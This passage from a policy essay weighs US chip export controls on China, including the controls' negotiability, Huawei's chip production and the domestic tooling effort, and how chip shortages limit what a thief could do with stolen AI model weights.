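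The US government can also trade away export controls in negotiations with China. During a truce in the trade dispute, the Commerce Department suspended its ownership rule for blacklisted companies in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). A Chinese developer deciding whether to copy Claude could reasonably expect any penalty to come late and be negotiable. American companies can strengthen their own defenses, for example by closing fraudulent accounts, without negotiating with Beijing.

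### China's own chips

Critics of the controls say that they will eventually leave the United States with neither sales nor leverage. When Chinese companies can't rely on Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and customers it needs to improve its chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but the mechanism he described is real. Each Chinese developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips also makes the switch easier for the next one.

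The main reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2015. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. A government that turns down chips seems unlikely to give up its own industry in return for more of them. Critics can answer that Chinese officials distrusted the offer because Washington had cut off the same chip three months earlier.

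Supporters also point to Huawei's limited chip output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip at the time did arithmetic about 80 percent as fast as an H800, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H800s, slightly fewer than one training run the size of Grok 4's would need. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of those chips in 2026, equal to about 480,000 H800s.

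Controls on chipmaking tools probably hurt Huawei more than controls on Nvidia's chips help it. Reuters reported that the Shenzhen prototype had not yet made a working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a more realistic date than the government's target of 2028. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow Huawei's growth, but it would give Chinese developers more computing power now, when the American lead is only months long.

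How much security American developers need also depends on whether China becomes self-reliant in chips. In the example above, a shortage of chips keeps a thief from serving 50 million users or training a successor. If China can make enough good chips by the early 2030s, that limit will disappear, and stolen weights will be about as useful in China as in the United States. The SL5 Task Force thinks developers could keep out the most capable states by 2028 or 2029 if they start preparing now, so chip controls may work just long enough to limit what a thief can do with stolen weights until then.
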